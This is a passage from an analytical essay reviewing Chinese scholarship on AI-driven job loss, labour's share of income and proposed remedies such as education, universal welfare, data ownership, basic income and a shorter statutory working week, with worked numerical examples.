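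Li and Wang point out that junior staff learn a profession by doing the checking, sorting and simple analysis that AI can now do. If firms stop paying beginners for this work, some may never become the experienced workers firms still want. This is the most plausible way for today's hiring gap to become lasting exclusion. Researchers need to follow young people for longer to see whether those who missed out on jobs at 23 are still behind at 33, after the economy has recovered.

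The third measure is labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Li and Wang explain it with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They arrange the economy's tasks in order along a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplified version, labour's share is

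s = N − I.

If N is 10 and I is 9.4, workers receive 60 per cent of income. If automation moves I to 9.6, their share falls to 40 per cent. If people also take up new tasks that move N to 10.2, their share returns to 60 per cent. In this model, Sun's forecast of exclusion would mean that I keeps rising faster than N until hardly any tasks remain for people.

A fall in labour's share of income does not by itself show that people are becoming useless, because workers can receive a smaller part of a much larger total. David Autor and B. N. Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounts for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. A steady share can also mislead, because a small group of very well-paid engineers could keep it up while many other people earned nothing.

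## Income, dignity and the remedies proposed

### What a payment leaves out

A welder who loses his job loses his wage, his colleagues, the use of his skill and a reason to get up in the morning. A benefit can replace the wage, but Sun is at least as worried about the other losses. In the English abstract, Sun traces the "empty and absurd" existence of the digital poor to the loss of the "opportunities and values offered by labor" and the exclusion that follows.

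Sun doesn't mention poverty there or list the values. Besides the chance to develop one's abilities, they presumably include a part in a society larger than one's family, which people get by making things others need. A monthly transfer would pay the welder's rent but provide neither. He would live on what other people produce, and they would need nothing from him.

Sun's article on consumption suggests another reason why money would not be enough. Sun argues that the more people buy for a brand's symbolic value, the more lost and empty they feel, and that some confuse owning things with the meaning of life. Personalised advertising on their phones could easily draw people with a basic income and no job into this kind of consumption.

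Many pensioners and full-time parents lead full lives without paid work, so "empty and absurd" is too strong as a general claim. Few people see them as failures for not having a job, which suggests that some of the emptiness of unemployment comes from how society regards the unemployed, which could change.

Marxists face a difficulty too. If the machinist's work is so alienating that she would flee it like the plague, losing it should be a relief. Sun could reply that even a bad job gives her a place among other people, and that she has no other way to get one. But then his complaint would be partly about the society that leaves her without an alternative.

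### Creative work as life's first need

Wang Tian'en, a philosopher at Sun's university, is much more hopeful. In *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* ("An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labour Theory in Information Technology"), Wang Tian'en (2024) asks why Marx and Engels wrote about liberating labour and even abolishing it, yet also called it humanity's first need. He argues that they wanted to abolish toil that loses its meaning through repetition, and that people need free, conscious, creative activity, which he calls "information work". He expects information work to become life's first need as AI takes over repetitive tasks in digital jobs as well as factories.

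On this view the machinist loses very little when a machine takes over her sewing, and she gains time to design clothes. Wang Tian'en looks for meaning in the task itself, whereas Sun's argument about exclusion concerns having a place in society. A hospital cleaner may find nothing creative in mopping an operating theatre and still know that the surgeon can't start until she has finished.

Wang Tian'en seems to assume that people can take up creative work once the drudgery is gone. If he means paid work, somebody has to buy it, and Sun thinks intelligent systems excel in creative fields such as poetry and music. If he means activity for its own sake, competition from machines matters less. People still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But most players don't earn a living from chess, and Wang Tian'en names no other source of income in his abstract. Sun assumes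 nearly the opposite, that people who find no work of any kind have nothing else to give their lives meaning.

Other Marxists accept this hopeful view only with conditions. Wang Shuixing also expected in 2021 that free labour would become life's first need, but he held that AI cannot dissolve the wage system unless a social revolution accompanies the technological one. In *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* ("Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of AI"), Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) accept that AI gives people more chance to direct their own work, but add that it leaves less room for living labour and produces new kinds of alienated labour. They think open-source communities resist capital's monopoly on knowledge but cannot break its control of the technology.

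### What Sun proposes

According to Chongqing University, Sun called in his lecture for recognition of the value and rights of labour, and for continued reform of education and training. He said schools should develop "new era individuals" who understand historical trends, and that people and machines should coexist and collaborate.

Labour rights mainly help people who have an employer. A courier could use them against an algorithm that sets impossible delivery times. The welder would need a right to be given work, which is a different and much more expensive demand. Sun's theory of value also creates a slight difficulty here, because if machines create value too, he can't base the dignity of human labour on its being the only source of value.

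The remedies in the English abstract are even broader. Sun wants people to build an ideal society, to evolve themselves, and to create an "ecological system" in which humans and intelligent machines grow together, so that everyone can develop freely and in all directions. "Evolution" could mean anything from adult education to brain implants. These aims are too general to tell a government which measures to fund.

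Sun is far more definite in the article on consumption, at least about ownership. Sun wants to abolish capitalist private ownership and have people build, own and share digital technology and data in common. The state would oversee a central database. Individuals would hold a basic stake in this public data capital and receive income from it when profits are first divided. Revenue from a data tax on digital companies would then be redistributed to everyone who produces data.

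The digital companies fund these measures, which address lost income. But people receive the money as consumers and producers of data, and a retired farmer without a smartphone produces hardly any data. If he is to receive the basic stake too, it needs a justification other than the data he supplies. Song Xianping's view that browsing is consumption rather than work raises the same problem for people who own smartphones.

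Sun proposes neither a basic income nor shorter working hours in the article, the abstract or the reported lecture.

### Would education help?

Education is a sensible answer to structural unemployment, but it may not help the individual welder. Cai Fang, an economist affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, observes in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024) that the people who get the new jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and are often from a different generation. He expects the gap between losing one job and finding another to widen.

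Cai wants free schooling to start at three or four, when children best acquire "non-cognitive" abilities such as empathy, in which he thinks people still have an advantage over AI. This may well be good policy, but a child who starts at three in 2026 won't turn eighteen until 2041.

A deeper problem is that AI might learn the new jobs as well. Three economists in Beijing examine this possibility in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's Self-Learning Ability, Employment Shocks and Statutory Working Hours"). Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) start from Acemoglu and Restrepo's line of tasks. Let *a* be a worker's productivity in the newest task divided by a machine's in the oldest, and *b* a worker's productivity divided by a machine's at I, the border between machines' tasks and people's. If I and the upper end of the line, N, both move up by the same small step *d*, wages grow by about

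(ln a − ln b) × d.

The original model assumes that people have a bigger advantage in new tasks, so *a* is greater than *b*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.1, wages rise by about 5 per cent. Bai, Zhu and Luo argue that this assumption no longer holds for AI, which learns a new task faster than a worker does and costs less than retraining the worker. They put both *a* and *b* close to 1, and wage growth falls to zero even though new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

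Their example is the job of telling whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a paper. People would have to set the first criteria, but the authors expect ChatGPT to take over the job soon afterwards. They assume the ratios near 1 rather than measure them, so they don't prove that retraining fails, but they do show that its success depends on *a* staying well above *b*. Sun is right to stress education if that condition holds. Otherwise, the welder may finish his course and find that a machine can already do the job he trained for.

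So Sun's main practical remedy, education, fits the milder part of his diagnosis. If employers don't need the digital poor at all, better qualifications won't change that. Education could still help with what they lose besides income, by teaching them to do something worthwhile with their free time, which is compatible with Sun's talk of free development. But they would need an income in the meantime, and his proposals on ownership would do more to provide one than his proposals on schools.

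### Protection for everyone

Cai (2025) bases his case for welfare on uncertainty about skills. In *从人工智能视角重新认识社会保障* ("Rethinking Social Security from the Perspective of AI"), he explains that social security has tried to help people in real trouble without supporting idlers, so officials have to work out who deserves help. But nobody can now predict whose skills AI will complement and whose it will replace, so a worker who trained for the wrong job has done nothing wrong. He may need to retrain more than once, or wait to see what happens. Cai concludes that protection should be universal enough to let him do either.

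The state would pay, largely by moving money from "investment in things" to "investment in people". Cai argues that physical investment in China brings diminishing returns, and that AI should make the country rich enough to afford more welfare. But he names no new tax, and a government that relies on taxing wages will not automatically collect the gains from AI. He finds parts of an unconditional basic income and of a basic pension without contributions useful, but advises against copying either in full.

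This mainly protects income. It also removes some of the shame, since people who get support as a matter of course don't have to prove that they have failed. In the 2024 article, Cai also suggests that society could recognise some unpaid activities as employment and pay for them through transfers. His example is a self-described writer who has published nothing. Labour surveys don't count her as employed because she hasn't done an hour's paid work in the past week. The transfer would solve her money problem. Official recognition might raise her standing a little, but it wouldn't bring her any readers.

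### State firms and a basic income

Chen Mingsheng, of China University of Political Science and Law, gives a more Marxist account in *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现* ("AI, Changes in the Mode of Production and Common Prosperity for All"). Chen (2024) argues that once automated plants make most goods, science and cooperation contribute most to wealth. The whole people built these up over generations, and even private inventions pass into common ownership when patents expire. Everyone therefore has a claim to a share of that wealth, which could be a basic income or something similar.

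Taxes would pay for part of the basic income. Chen notes that a high digital or robot tax could stop or slow the fall in prices as AI spreads through an industry, and move the difference to the state. In the automated factories example, the price of 100 units dropped from 120 to 90. A tax of 20 would hold the price at 110, so buyers, including people living on the basic income, would pay the tax.

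Chen thinks that taxes won't be enough and that the key source of money is the profits of state firms. He expects state ownership to grow, because state firms have more capital, take a longer view and tend to operate in industries that suit automation. With fewer staff, they should also have fewer of the management problems that come from long chains of delegated authority. He says that handing over their profits won't discourage investment, since the firms belong to the people. But it will leave the firms less to invest. He concedes that profit rates fall once a whole industry has adopted AI, so the money could shrink just when more people need it, unless the state protects its firms from competition.

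Unlike Cai, Chen has a detailed answer to the loss of purpose. He quotes Marx and Engels's picture of a communist society in which a person may hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner. Readers have long wondered how an industrial economy could run like that, and Chen answers that AI will do the work that has to follow a schedule, so most people won't need to. He says they can volunteer, make art or sell the fish they catch, and that many will find jobs that meet emotional and intellectual needs. But he relies on the outdated claim, also made by Yuan Wei, that AI cannot create anything new, and on the claim that it cannot do "spiritual" work. The second claim is more plausible where people want another person, as a lonely patient might.

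### A shorter working week

Bai, Zhu and Luo object to basic income partly because people also work for recognition, identity and enjoyment. They fear that if the state guaranteed everyone an income, owners would replace workers faster and deprive them of the right to work. But owners already replace workers when it is profitable, and someone with a guaranteed income can more easily refuse a bad job. They also worry that people would choose to stop working, which is an odd objection if there are too few jobs for everyone.

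They would rather cut statutory working hours. If AI reduces the work available to 100 people from 4,000 hours a week to 3,500, firms can keep the 40-hour week and employ 87 or 88 of them, or employ all 100 for 35 hours a week.

Whether firms hire depends on the price of overtime. Take a clinic with seven nurses on 40 hours at 50 yuan an hour, and suppose that the legal week falls to 35 hours. The clinic still needs 280 hours, so it can hire an eighth nurse or pay the seven for five hours' overtime each. In the authors' model, hiring is cheaper when

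b < (θ − 1) × w × H,

where *b* is the fixed cost of employing one more person, θ the overtime rate as a multiple of normal pay, *w* the hourly wage and H the new legal week. At time and a half, the limit is 0.5 × 50 × 35 = 875 yuan a week. If recruitment, training and social insurance come to 1,000 yuan, the clinic will choose overtime. Double pay for overtime would raise the limit to 1,750 and make hiring the better choice. The authors therefore want the law to restrict overtime and make it dearer, and the government to lower the cost of hiring.

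Each nurse's weekly pay would meanwhile fall from 2,000 yuan to 1,750. To prevent this, Bai, Zhu and Luo want hourly pay to rise, to about 57 yuan in this example. The clinic would then bear the expense instead of the nurses, and its weekly wage bill would rise from 14,000 yuan to 16,000. Bai, Zhu and Luo expect more expensive labour to push firms to develop more AI, and they count this as an advantage because the policy wouldn't hold back technology. But the higher hourly pay also gives the clinic a reason to do without the eighth nurse.

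The authors cite a Spanish pilot of a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and about 70 British companies that tried a four-day week. These cases show that some firms can manage shorter hours, but they do not show that those firms hire more people, and the authors say the details need much more empirical work. In *智能社会的就业与退休* ("Employment and Retirement in an Intelligent Society"), the sociologist Zhang Yi (2025) thinks China's working week could fall to four and a half days, or 35 hours or less, but only if technology advances faster than the population ages.

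Of these measures, only shorter hours are designed to preserve both the wage and the job. They share out the demand for human labour, so they work only if a reasonable amount of it remains. If AI reduced the 4,000 hours to 400, each of the 100 people would work four hours a week, and no employer would pay a full wage for that unless forced to. The people who need work must also be able to do the work that becomes available. The clinic may well have a job for an eighth nurse, but the welder is not trained to do it.
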